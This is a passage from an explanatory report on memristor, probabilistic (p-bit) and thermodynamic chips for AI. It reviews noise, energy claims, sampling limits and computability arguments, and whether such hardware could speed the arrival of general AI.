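A third option is to leave the analogue weights unchanged and train small digital adapters to correct for their errors. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning task under simulated noise from 37.98% to 70.74%, still about 15 points below the digital version.

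### Noise and long reasoning

Multiple-choice tests may understate the problem, because a model that reasons at length has many chances to go wrong. In *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated ReRAM errors in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million weights. They measured noise as the typical error in a weight as a share of the largest weight in its 64 by 64 block. They also flipped 1% of the bits in part of each weight to represent stuck devices.

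| Setting | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Energy on MATH-500 (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 57.1% | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| Memristors, 0.5% noise | 56.8% | 49.6% | 0.04 |
| Memristors, 1% noise | 53.6% | 40.5% | 0.06 |
| Memristors, 1.5% noise | 49.1% | 27.3% | 0.33 |
| Memristors, 2% noise | 39.8% | 11.4% | 2.63 |

At the highest noise level, the memristor system used more energy than the GPU because the model's output was long and repetitive, even though each token still took little energy. About half of its wrong responses contained no final answer.

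Wu and colleagues tried three remedies that need no retraining. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering helped when noise was 1% or less, but it required 5 to 18 times as many tokens, and at 2% noise the reasoning broke down. Showing the model two worked examples slightly lowered its accuracy but kept its answers short, which cut the energy used at 2% noise from 2.63 to 0.60 joules.

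Running several copies of the same component and averaging their outputs worked best. If the errors are independent, averaging four copies halves them. Using four copies of the feed-forward parts, the sections of each layer outside attention, raised the model's mathematics score from 11.4% to 30.1%. Errors in the early layers did the most harm, so Wu and colleagues then copied only the first quarter of the layers in the larger Qwen3-1.7B. That raised its score from 19.0% to 53.8%, compared with 74.0% on a GPU. It also cut energy use from 7.2 to 0.3 joules, compared with 4.6 joules on the GPU. The memristor area grew by about 70%.

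A 15-fold energy saving would be valuable in a phone, even with a weaker model. It would help frontier research less, because developers there want the most capable model they can get. Larger models seem to tolerate analogue errors better in Karfakis and Gupta's tests, so frontier models might lose less capability, but those tests didn't involve long reasoning.

### Why training is harder

Training has to send errors backwards through the same arrays and then rewrite the weights, and analogue devices add errors at each stage.

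The biggest problem is adjusting the weights. Suppose a device has 16 levels between −1 and 1, so neighbouring levels are about 0.13 apart. A training step might require a change of 0.001, which is too small for the device to make. More than a hundred such changes would have to add up before it could move by one level. Many devices also respond unevenly, so a pulse up and an equal pulse down don't cancel out. Over thousands of steps, this pulls the weights away from the values they should reach in training.

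In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) save up small weight changes and write them to the device only when they are large enough. Doing this for every weight would require a second, more precise memory as large as the model. They avoid most of that extra memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training only small adapters, an approach they tested with Llama-3-8B under simulated noise. This customises a finished model, which still has to be trained on conventional chips first.

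Even perfectly accurate memristors would save less in training than in inference, because a GPU in training already uses the weights for thousands of tokens each time it loads them. Training would also require constantly rewriting the weights, which would slow the memristor chip down and wear it out.

Researchers have trained only small systems on real memristors. University groups have trained arrays to recognise handwritten digits and similar images. More recently, the University of Hong Kong (HKU, 2026) announced an associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from part of it. The training measures the defects of the particular chip and compensates for them, so the result can't simply be copied to another chip. According to 香港中通社's *港大團隊開發芯片突破類腦聯想記憶的容量極限* (2026), the chip, which has a 64 by 64 array, stores about twice as much as the best earlier design and uses up to 8.8 times less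 energy than conventional methods.

### Solving equations in a single step

Crossbars can also run the multiplication in reverse. In the earlier example, voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 V produced currents of 7 and 3 µA. If amplifiers feed the outputs back to the inputs, the circuit can start from the currents and settle on the voltages that would produce them. This solves a system of equations, a task that takes a digital chip many operations.

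The circuit's answer is only as accurate as its devices. A Peking University team overcame this limit in a 2025 paper in *Nature Electronics*, the source of the projected 1,000-fold lead over the H100. Suppose the circuit gives a rough answer of 0.11 and 0.19 V. A second set of crossbars multiplies these values precisely, by splitting each number across several devices, and gets 6.8 and 3.15 µA. The targets were 7 and 3, so the error is 0.2 and −0.15. The rough solver then computes a correction. Even if the correction is 10% off, the new answer is about 0.101 and 0.201 V, ten times closer. By repeating the cycle, the team reached 24-bit precision with devices that have only eight levels each, on grids of up to 16 by 16.

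Ordinary language-model inference has no such equations to solve, but some training methods solve them to choose better adjustments to the weights. Developers often avoid these methods because the equations take a lot of computation on digital chips. The company Anatrix has put the Peking University research onto a single chip, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds, and the method reduced the computation needed to update weights by 92% and 56% in tests with two AI models. If these results held for large models, the chip would be an example of hardware making a better algorithm practical, but updating the weights is only part of the computation in training.

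### The Max-Cut chip

A memristor circuit can also search for a good solution to a problem that has too many possibilities to check. One such problem is Max-Cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If four points are joined in a square, separating the left pair from the right pair puts two links between the groups, but grouping opposite corners together puts all four there. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ ways to divide 96 points.

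Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Zhejiang University built a chip for this problem and described it in *Science* in December 2026. Memristors store the links, and each point has a circuit that settles into one of two states. The states influence one another through the memristors until the whole system comes to rest. The system can get stuck in a division that is far from the best but that no single move would improve, so the team gradually changes the circuit's behaviour during the search to help it escape. According to the abstract, reprinted by 未玖 (2026) in *《科学》（20261203出版）一周论文导读*, the whole loop runs in analogue hardware, with no conversion to digital between steps. In the group's 2023 version, a computer had to update the states at each step.

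GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026) distinguishes the chip the team built from a larger circuit it simulated. The chip has 96 variables, any two of which can interact. The most striking figures, at most 1 microsecond and 69.9 nanojoules to reach a target score, come from the simulated circuit, which has 800 variables. A grid linking 800 points has about 70 times as many crossings as one linking 96, so wire resistance and device errors would be harder to control. The reported time also excludes loading the problem, reading the answer, and trying again if the answer isn't good enough.

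Solving such problems quickly could help with tasks like planning routes or laying out circuits. A language model doesn't solve Max-Cut to write its next token, so the chip would bring general AI sooner only if a new kind of model relied on this sort of search.

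## Probabilistic chips

A probabilistic chip computes with random noise, which causes errors in a memristor chip. Its circuits fluctuate between two states, and the user controls the odds of each. Supporters expect huge energy savings because AI systems that write text or make pictures also produce random outputs. Researchers have predicted 10,000-fold and even 10-million-fold savings, but they calculated both figures for hardware that nobody has tested.

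### Sampling and p-bits

Sampling means drawing outcomes at random so that each one appears with a chosen probability, as with a loaded die. It becomes difficult when many variables affect one another. About 10²³⁶ different black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels are possible, so a computer can't list them all with their probabilities.

An energy-based model avoids this problem by giving each version a score, called its energy. A version's probability is proportional to e^(−E), where E is its energy, so versions with lower energy are more likely. This energy is a number in the model, unrelated to the chip's electricity use.

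The basic circuit is the probabilistic bit, or p-bit. Researchers usually write its two states as −1 and +1, and it follows this rule:

m = sgn(tanh(I) + r)

Here, I is the p-bit's input, r is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and sgn turns any positive number into +1 and any negative number into −1. If I is 0.5, tanh(I) is about 0.46, so the p-bit gives +1 whenever r is above −0.46, which happens 73% of the time. An input of 0 makes +1 and −1 equally likely, and an input of 3 gives +1 almost every time.

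The input comes from a fixed bias and from the p-bit's neighbours, whose states the circuit multiplies by weights and adds up. Suppose two p-bits have no bias and a weight of 0.5 between them. The energy is then −0.5 times the product of their states:

| First p-bit | Second p-bit | Energy | e^(−energy) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 36.6% |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 36.6% |
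| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 13.4% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 13.4% |

A machine can sample from this table without calculating it, using a procedure called Gibbs sampling. The machine updates the first p-bit using the current state of the second, then the second using the new state of the first, and repeats. If the second p-bit is at +1, the first has an input of 0.5 and becomes +1 with a probability of 73%. After enough rounds, the four combinations appear about as often as the table predicts. In a larger network, p-bits with no direct connection can update at the same time, which suits a chip with many small circuits.

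### Related machines

Several other kinds of machine also find answers by letting a physical system settle, and news reports often mix them up.

| Machine | What each unit holds | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| P-bit machine | −1 or +1 | Random fluctuations, weighted by the neighbours |
| Continuous thermodynamic computer | Any value in a range, such as a voltage | Natural noise, and relaxation towards low energy |
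| Oscillator machine | The timing of a repeating signal | Oscillators pull one another into or out of step |
| Quantum annealer | A quantum bit | Quantum effects, usually near absolute zero |

Continuous thermodynamic computers are best suited to linear algebra. Once the voltages have settled into random fluctuations around a resting point, their averages give the solution to a system of equations, and the way they vary together gives the inverse of a matrix. The American company Normal Computing demonstrated matrix inversion on a circuit board with eight linked circuits. In 2025 it finished designing a chip, the CN101, for linear algebra and sampling. Continuous thermodynamic computers could also generate data, and *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) describes a design with one continuous unit for each feature of the data, such as a pixel.

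Oscillator machines and quantum annealers mostly search for a single low-energy state, which represents a good solution to a problem such as Max-Cut. A p-bit machine can do that and can also produce a range of states with the right probabilities, as a generative model requires.

The way a problem is expressed can affect speed more than the hardware does. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a p-bit machine whose units hold values between 0 and 1. The machine factored 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times as fast as a software method that used 133 two-state units. Replacing those with two continuous units made the software about 3,000 times as fast on the same ordinary processor, and the hardware contributed the remaining factor of 11. A method designed specifically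 for this kind of problem was faster still.

### A million p-bits against a GPU

*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest programmable p-bit machine, which has a million p-bits spread over 18 FPGAs and makes a trillion updates a second. Each FPGA stores its weights next to the circuits that use them and sends other FPGAs only the latest states of its boundary p-bits, at one bit each.

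The team tested it on spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. Every point in a cubic grid has a state of −1 or +1. Each link between points is randomly set to lower the energy either when the two states match or when they differ, and no arrangement of states suits every link. The machine starts with strong fluctuations and gradually weakens them, so the p-bits settle into a low-energy arrangement. The table shows what the machine and an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation GPU from 2022, each needed to come within 0.005 energy units per point of the best arrangement known.

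| System | Time | Power | Energy | Energy saving over the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50,653 points** | | | | |
| GPU | 13.3 s | 148 W | 2,000 J | |
| 6 FPGAs, slow clock | 18.3 s | 151 W | 2,800 J | 0.7 times |
| 6 FPGAs, fast clock | 0.18 s | 170 W | 31 J | 64 times |
| **1,000,000 points** | | | | |
| GPU | 19.6 s | 297 W | 5,800 J | |
| 18 FPGAs, normal clock | 1.13 s | 1,440 W | 1,600 J | 3.6 times |
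| 18 FPGAs, fast clock | 0.78 s | 1,450 W | 1,100 J | 5.1 times |

The smaller machine used less than 2% of the GPU's energy when its p-bits ran 500 times as fast as the links between FPGAs could safely support. At that speed, p-bits near a boundary often use out-of-date information about their neighbours, so each sweep, in which every p-bit updates once, achieves less. According to the team's fitted curves, cutting the remaining error tenfold takes about 6,200 times as many sweeps at the slow clock and 23,000 times as many at the fast one. For this target, the extra speed easily made up for the less effective sweeps.

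These results come from working machines, but the team took the FPGA power figures from design reports and measured the GPU's power as it ran. The times exclude loading the problem. Including it reduces the smaller machine's speed advantage from 73-fold to 20-fold, and the full machine's from 25-fold to 7.5-fold.

The GPU could also have run this task faster. Its program took 20 trillionths of a second per update at full size, while programs written only for this type of grid have taken 3 to 5 trillionths on a much older GPU. A GPU that ran four to seven times as fast at the same power would cancel most or all of the full machine's energy advantage. Aadit and colleagues consider their program the fairer comparison because, like their machine, it accepts any sparse network.

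However, FPGAs are an inefficient way to build p-bits. In the large machine, each FPGA draws 80 watts, about 49 of which are static power. The team projects that a dedicated chip could solve the smaller problem with 1/24,000 of the GPU's energy. That figure is based on a detailed circuit design, but nobody has made the chip.

The smaller machine also reached the best possible score on a well-known Max-Cut problem with 20,000 points in 14% of its attempts. These results show that p-bits can work together on a large scale, but not that they can run a useful AI model.

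### Why sampling can be slow

Gibbs sampling gives the right probabilities only after enough updates, which can mean a very large number. Suppose the weight between the two p-bits in the earlier example were 5 instead of 0.5. Under the right probabilities, they would agree nearly all the time, half the time at +1 and half at −1. To get from one agreement to the other, one of them has to change first, and the chance of that is about 1 in 22,000 at each update. A machine that made 1,000 updates would probably produce only one of the two arrangements.

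This problem is known as slow mixing. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a model trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes. Almost nothing in the data looks like a mixture of the two, so a well-trained model gives such mixtures a very high energy. The sampler changes only a few details at a time, so it has to pass through these unlikely pictures to get from a dog to an aeroplane. This energy barrier rises as the model fits the data better.

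Slow mixing also harms training. A common method for training energy-based models compares samples taken with units fixed to real data to samples taken when the model runs freely, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Most of the computation is sampling, so a p-bit chip could in principle do most of its own training. But if slow mixing confines the free-running samples to one part of the model's distribution, the adjustments point in the wrong direction, and the model can stop improving or get worse.

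### The 10,000-fold figure

Jelinčič and most of the other researchers on the paper work at Extropic, an American start-up founded on the expectation that energy will limit AI's growth. The company's results range from measurements on simple circuits to estimates for chips that are not yet available.

The best-supported result comes from the X0, a test chip that Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates to early 2025. It contains p-bits and similar circuits that sample from simple distributions. Earlier p-bit designs often relied on unusual magnetic devices, while Extropic's use only ordinary transistors, whose natural electrical noise supplies the randomness. Measurements showed that the input voltage controls the odds as intended and the circuit produces a new random state in about 100 nanoseconds. Extropic has sent dozens of desktop systems containing the X0 to early users. The X0 is good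 evidence that the p-bits work, but it has too few of them to run a generative model.

The 10,000-fold figure applies to a larger chip that Jelinčič and colleagues simulated. It runs a "denoising thermodynamic model", which avoids much of the slow mixing by splitting the task into easier steps:

1. The system starts with a grid of random bits.
2. A small energy-based model takes this noisy picture as input and samples a slightly cleaner one. Links to the noisy picture keep the new one close to it, so the sampler doesn't have to cross high barriers.
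3. The cleaner picture becomes the input to the next model in the chain.
4. After up to eight such steps, the last model produces the finished picture.

Image generators called diffusion models also remove noise step by step, but they use a neural network, whereas this method uses only p-bits.

The energy estimate is the number of steps, times the number of Gibbs rounds in each step, times the number of p-bits, times the energy of one update. For eight steps with a grid of 70 by 70, that gives:

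8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules per picture

At one picojoule each, a digital chip could perform only about 20,000 multiply-accumulates with 20 nanojoules. The estimate of 2 femtojoules per update includes the random circuit, the circuit that combines the neighbours' influences, the clock, and communication between p-bits. Only the random circuit existed in silicon, so most of the estimated energy is modelled rather than measured. For the GPU, the team divided the number of operations by the manufacturer's stated efficiency. This understates the energy a GPU would use in practice, so this part of the comparison favours the GPU.

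The task was also very easy by current standards. The models generated 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with each pixel either black or white. Jelinčič and colleagues warn that they can't handle harder data simply by enlarging their grid. Adding p-bits without adding connections sometimes made the pictures worse, because a wiring pattern convenient for a chip may not match the patterns in the data.

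For small colour photographs, the team combined the p-bits with a conventional neural network that translates between pictures and bits. This hybrid matched a purely conventional image generator whose network was ten times larger. In the team's estimate, the p-bits use almost no energy, but the remaining network still has to run on a digital chip, which reduces the total energy saving from 10,000-fold to roughly tenfold (an example of Amdahl's law).

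### Z1 and Z1T

Extropic has since designed a much larger chip, the Z1. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and draws less than one watt. The company had sent the design for manufacture by summer 2026 and plans to offer early access in 2027. It also plans a cluster of about 3,700 Z1 chips, which would have a billion p-bits in total.

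In *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026) estimate that updating every p-bit on the Z1 once will take about 0.3 nanojoules, and that the chip will do this between one million and ten million times a second. That comes to at most 3 milliwatts, far below the one-watt limit in the specification. If the finished chip drew close to a watt, each round of updates would use hundreds of times the estimated energy. Measurements on the Z1 could therefore confirm the large savings Extropic predicts or show that they are much smaller.

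The paper also presents software for converting programs that use randomness into a form the Z1 can run. The examples, all run in simulation, include population growth and daily movements in financial markets, for which sampling is a large part of the computation.

Extropic's first attempt at a language model for this hardware is Z1T. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published in September, estimates that it would use less than a hundredth of the energy of an H100. The design differs from an ordinary transformer in several ways:

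- **Sparse connections.** Each output in the parts that run on the Z1 depends on four inputs. In a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights like the one in an ordinary transformer, it would depend on 4,096.
- **Low precision.** The weights have 4 bits each.
- **Local attention.** Z1T replaces standard attention with a version whose calculations involve fewer and closer connections.
- **A companion chip.** An FPGA on the same board does the calculations that the Z1 can't.

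Unexpectedly, Z1T also averages the outputs of its p-bits instead of sampling an answer from them. The averages are ordinary numbers, which the chip passes to the next layer of the neural network. This makes the network's arithmetic imprecise, because averaging reduces the randomness without removing it. Averaging 256 independent outputs of −1 or +1 can still leave a typical error of about 0.06, and halving that error takes four times as many outputs.

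A hundredfold saving would still be valuable however the chip achieved it, but the figure is an estimate, and some of the saving may come from the sparse model doing less arithmetic. The chip's advantage in a data centre also depends on how many requests the H100 handles at once. In Verma's work, batching alone made the H100 44 times as efficient.

How capable such a sparse model can become matters more for general AI. Extropic trained Z1T models of several sizes and found a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's size, the computation used to train it and its prediction error. The company describes the trend as parallel to that of ordinary transformers, with the number of connections as an extra factor. This is encouraging because it suggests that sparse models keep improving as they grow, but parallel trends can still be far apart. If a sparse model needed ten times as much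 training to reach the same quality, it could be cheaper to run and still delay the development of a more capable model.

### Where a 10-million-fold advantage comes from

An even larger figure comes from *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025), in which Whitelam simulated a continuous thermodynamic computer that recognises handwritten digits and compared its energy use with that of a small neural network.

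The neural network performs 26,432 multiply-accumulates per digit, which use about 26 nanojoules at one picojoule each. Whitelam expresses this energy in units of kT, the typical energy of random thermal motion, which is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One multiply-accumulate uses about 2 × 10⁸ kT, so the whole network uses about 5 × 10¹² kT per digit.

The thermodynamic computer has 74 noisy units, and the energies within it are all close to kT. Whitelam adds up three costs:

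| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Supplying the 784 pixels | 10³ kT, or up to 10⁵ if each has to be copied to many units |
| Maintaining 63,143 weights and biases | Nothing if they are fixed in the hardware, otherwise up to 10⁵ kT |
| Heat released as the units settle | 10⁴ kT |

The total is around 10⁵ kT. Dividing 5 × 10¹² by 10⁵ gives 5 × 10⁷, which Whitelam reports as an advantage of more than 10⁷.

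The calculation leaves out most of the hardware that a real machine would need around the noisy units. That hardware has to turn each stored pixel into a physical signal, start the process, stop it at the right moment, and measure the outputs reliably enough for a digital computer to use. If supplying each of the 784 pixels and reading each of the 10 outputs took one picojoule, the same as a single multiply-accumulate, those 794 picojoules alone would reduce the advantage from more than 10 million to about 33.

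A larger network might do better, because the number of internal calculations can grow faster than the number of inputs and outputs. But the advantage would then depend on a great many units and connections working at energies close to the noise. The simulated computer also made about three times as many mistakes as the neural network, getting 92.0% of digits right compared with 97.3%.

*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a similar saving of about 10⁷, also theoretical, for a full-size image-generation network with a small digital interface.

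Whitelam has also applied the idea to generating pictures. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025), a simulated network of 1,296 continuous units starts from noise and moves towards a handwritten digit without a neural network to guide it. During training, pictures dissolve into noise, and software adjusts the connections to make the reverse process as likely as possible. This also minimises the heat the system would release when it generates a picture.

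The units could be electrical circuits, mechanical oscillators or superconducting oscillators, with natural timescales of roughly a microsecond, a millisecond and a nanosecond respectively. Oscillators could therefore generate pictures as well as solve problems like Max-Cut. Whitelam trained the system on only three images, though, and some results were mixtures of different digits. The simulation demonstrates the principle, but a comparison with a modern image generator would require a far larger system.

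### Whether generative AI is "inherently probabilistic"

Advocates of p-bit chips often argue that AI is probabilistic by nature. Extropic calls AI algorithms "inherently probabilistic", and its *TSU 101* (2025) has the heading "Generative AI is Sampling". A chip built for sampling would be the obvious choice if sampling were most of the computation in AI.

Language model software usually picks each token at random, using the model's probabilities. This choice needs only one random number, and nearly all the computation comes before it. Llama-3.1-8B does about 16 billion arithmetic operations to calculate the probabilities for its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Even if choosing a token took ten operations for every entry in the vocabulary, that would add about 1.3 million operations, or 0.008% of the total.

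By Amdahl's law, a chip that eliminated this step would reduce the total arithmetic by less than one part in 10,000. Software overhead can make the step take a larger share of the time on a GPU, but better software can reduce that overhead without a new kind of chip. Users can also turn the randomness off and always take the most likely token, in which case the model still works and does as much arithmetic as before.

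Extropic acknowledges this in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025), explaining that today's systems do a lot of matrix multiplication before they sample, and that its own hardware would skip the multiplication. The company is therefore proposing to replace current models with ones that get their results mainly by sampling. Z1T is a more cautious design, since it keeps much of the structure of a transformer and uses the p-bits for arithmetic.

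The best reply to the objection is that the hardware lottery produced this division of work. Long chains of Gibbs sampling take a lot of compute on a GPU, so researchers have put most of the effort into the neural network. Singh, Mohseni-Rajaee and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* and show what a different division could look like.

An ordinary diffusion model adds noise to each part of the data separately. Singh and colleagues instead let the parts influence one another as the noise increases, using the same connections as the physical system they want to model. To reverse the process, their method first uses a small neural network to estimate the clean state. P-bits then run ten short chains of Gibbs sampling from that estimate, and the software selects one of the results, favouring those most likely to have led to the current noisy state.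 Generating one sample over 100 steps takes 49,500 sweeps through the whole system, so fast sampling hardware would speed it up substantially.

The team tested the method in software on a simple magnet and on a spin glass with 1,000 points. In both cases the samples matched the correct distribution more closely than those from ordinary diffusion, though the spin-glass samples were still less varied than they should have been. Singh and colleagues also report that an FPGA is about 100 times as energy-efficient as a GPU at generating random numbers, but that figure doesn't include the neural network or the rest of the process.

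Physicists already know how strongly each pair of points in a magnet interacts, and the method depends on that knowledge. Nobody knows these strengths in advance for the words in a book or the pixels in a photograph, so a system for ordinary data would first have to learn them, perhaps with another energy-based model. Singh and colleagues leave that for future work. The interactions in text can also link words thousands of tokens apart, while each p-bit on the Z1 connects only to 16 others nearby. Until somebody trains a sampling-based model that learns language about as well as a transformer, there is a stronger case for using p-bit chips in physics and optimisation than for expecting them to bring general AI sooner.

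## What a different chip can and cannot change in principle

Spiking, memristor and probabilistic chips differ from GPUs in how they calculate and how much energy they use. Some researchers have argued that such hardware could also compute things no digital computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. That is very unlikely, so any benefit has to come from computing the same things faster or with less energy, which can still affect which ideas researchers try.

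### Computability and cost

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed list of rules. The Church-Turing thesis is that this machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "step-by-step calculation" is an informal idea, but the other general definitions of it that mathematicians proposed turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. An ordinary computer can do everything Turing's machine can until the computer runs out of memory.

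A digital computer can also imitate all three kinds of chip. For a spiking chip, software applies the same rule to each neuron at each time step. For a probabilistic chip, it replaces the electrical noise with random numbers. An analogue chip is harder because its voltages change continuously, so software has to calculate them in small steps. Suppose a capacitor leaks charge at a rate proportional to the charge it still holds. After a certain time, exactly 36.79% remains. The simplest simulation method gives these answers:

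| Time steps | Charge remaining | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.87% | 1.92 |
| 100 | 36.60% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 36.77% | 0.018 |

Each tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as many steps. Better methods need far fewer, but the computer still does many operations to imitate what the capacitor does by itself. The work of simulating these chips grows roughly in proportion to the number of devices and connections and the length of time simulated. Quantum computers are different because the known ways of simulating them can take exponentially longer.

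In some systems tiny errors grow quickly, so a simulation can't predict exactly what one chip will do. But noise would stop the chip itself from doing exactly the same thing twice, so the simulation only has to produce the same range of behaviour as the chip.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

The best-known argument that neural hardware could go beyond Turing machines comes from Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*. They proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its outputs back in as inputs, can compute more than a Turing machine if its weights are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, with no rule for calculating them, so a single weight can hold an infinite amount of information.

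Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In a simplified example, a network could do this if one of its weights contained the answers. Suppose that the programs are numbered and that the weight, written in binary, is 0.0110…, where each digit after the point is 1 if the program with that number stops and 0 if it doesn't. The network reads the first digit by doubling the weight and checking whether the result is at least 1. It then removes the part before the point and repeats these steps until it reaches the digit for the program in question.

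These networks can solve any problem given exponential time, but Siegelmann and Sontag think the networks are unlikely to solve the hardest search problems, such as Max-Cut, in a reasonable time.

*The Power of Analogue-digital Machines* describes two objections from the logician Martin Davis. One is that the network gives uncomputable answers only because somebody supplied it with uncomputable information. The other is that nobody could confirm that a machine had this power, because an ordinary program could produce any finite list of correct answers by storing the list. This second objection is a problem for experiments such as Younger's (2017), which tested an optical network for abilities beyond a Turing machine's.

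Siegelmann's laboratory answers the first objection in UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, arguing that nobody has to write the number down because any process that a real number affects might have the extra power. But we have no reason to expect a number that occurs naturally in a material to contain the answers to useful questions.

Noise is a more serious problem. Reading the hundredth binary digit of a weight requires a device accurate to about one part in 10³⁰, while the memristors in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations gave about 4 bits of precision. Better manufacturing can't solve this. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that with any realistic noise, however small, an analogue or spiking network can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can, even with unlimited time. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states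 and no other memory. It can tell whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s, but it can't check whether the brackets match in a formula if there is no limit on the formula's length.

Noise makes very similar states impossible to tell apart reliably. If a wire carries between 0 and 1 volt with about a millivolt of noise, it can represent at most a few hundred distinct values, however precisely an engineer sets the voltage.

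This doesn't make analogue chips weaker than GPUs in principle. A GPU with 80 GB of memory also has a finite, though enormous, number of states, and no real machine has an endless tape. Maass and Orponen also proved that an analogue network can match any finite automaton with perfect reliability if the noise stays within a small enough limit. Digital circuits do have a practical advantage, because they restore every value to a clean 0 or 1, which stops small errors from building up.

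### Whether physical randomness adds power

P-bits get their randomness from physical noise, while computers usually use pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a short starting value called a seed. True randomness can't let a computer solve a yes-or-no problem that it couldn't otherwise solve, because a machine without it could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. But 100 flips have about 10³⁰ sequences, so randomness might still save a huge amount of time.

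Randomness seems to help with some problems. To check whether two long algebraic formulas are always equal, a computer can put random numbers into both. If the formulas differ, the results will almost certainly differ. Nobody has found a fast method that works for every pair of formulas without using randomness, and *Derandomize PIT one class up* still listed the general problem as open in August 2026.

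Most complexity theorists nevertheless expect that randomness never saves much time on yes-or-no problems, a conjecture written as P = BPP. P is the set of problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. BPP is the set that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Theorists expect the two to be equal mainly because, if certain problems are as hard as they seem, a formula can stretch a short seed into a long sequence that works as well as true randomness in any fast algorithm. A computer could then try all the short seeds.

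Researchers have already removed the randomness from many algorithms. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reported a new example in July. The problem is to pair up two groups, such as workers and jobs, using only permitted pairs. The new fast parallel algorithm does this without the random numbers that earlier ones needed.

Sampling is slightly different because it needs random input, without which a machine gives the same output every time. But a few hundred random bits are enough to seed a good generator, and no known practical test can distinguish its output from true randomness. P-bits can make random numbers more efficiently, but a p-bit chip needs about as many rounds of Gibbs sampling as a GPU running the same model, so slow mixing affects both.

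### Neuromorphic completeness

Engineers call a system Turing-complete if it could run any program, given enough memory. Many brain-inspired chips may not qualify, because they offer only a few operations and give approximate results. In Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *A system hierarchy for brain-inspired computing*, the team proposed a looser standard called neuromorphic completeness. A system meets it if, for any computable function f and any permitted error ε, it can produce a function F that satisfies:

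‖F(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every valid input x

A neural network with one hidden layer can't run a general program because it has no loops, but it can approximate the program's results by storing, in effect, which output goes with which input. It is therefore neuromorphic-complete but not Turing-complete.

The team built a compiler that uses this freedom. It divides a program into pieces, matches them to operations the chip can do exactly, and replaces the rest with small neural networks. For a function such as eˣ − 1, the compiler could approximate the whole expression, or approximate only eˣ and do the subtraction exactly. On a memristor design, such choices reduced the area needed for a speech-recognition network from about 121 square millimetres to 2.

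The same five networks for steering a bicycle behaved identically on a GPU, on a neuromorphic chip called Tianjic and on the memristor design. The compiler also handled a simulation of flocking birds. Larger errors put individual birds in different places, but the flock kept its general character as long as the errors stayed limited.

Relaxing exact equivalence therefore lets developers write a program once and run it on very different chips, and it lets engineers trade accuracy against chip area. This doesn't guarantee that the result will be fast or small. Zhang and colleagues found that the area grew exponentially when they approximated too much at once. GPUs are also neuromorphic-complete, so neuromorphic completeness doesn't give a chip any ability that a GPU lacks.

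### The hardware lottery

If different chips can run the same programs, they can influence AI only through speed, price and convenience. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this influence has often decided which research ideas succeed.

Deep learning is Hooker's main example. By 1989, researchers had trained image-recognition networks with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust the weights. Hooker says deep networks gained wide acceptance only about three decades after most of these methods were invented, largely because CPUs were bad at multiplying large matrices. GPUs were much better at it. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

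This is good evidence that an unsuitable chip can delay an important idea. However, deep learning also needed large collections of labelled images and better training methods. The Google result shows that CPUs could also do the job, at a much higher price. Without GPUs, deep learning would still have arrived, but probably later.

Specialised chips could make the lottery more unfair. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds, might be losing to transformers for a similar reason. Few companies will build a new chip for an unproven idea, because one typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop when Hooker was writing. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends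 that researchers develop algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which could also create a market for it.

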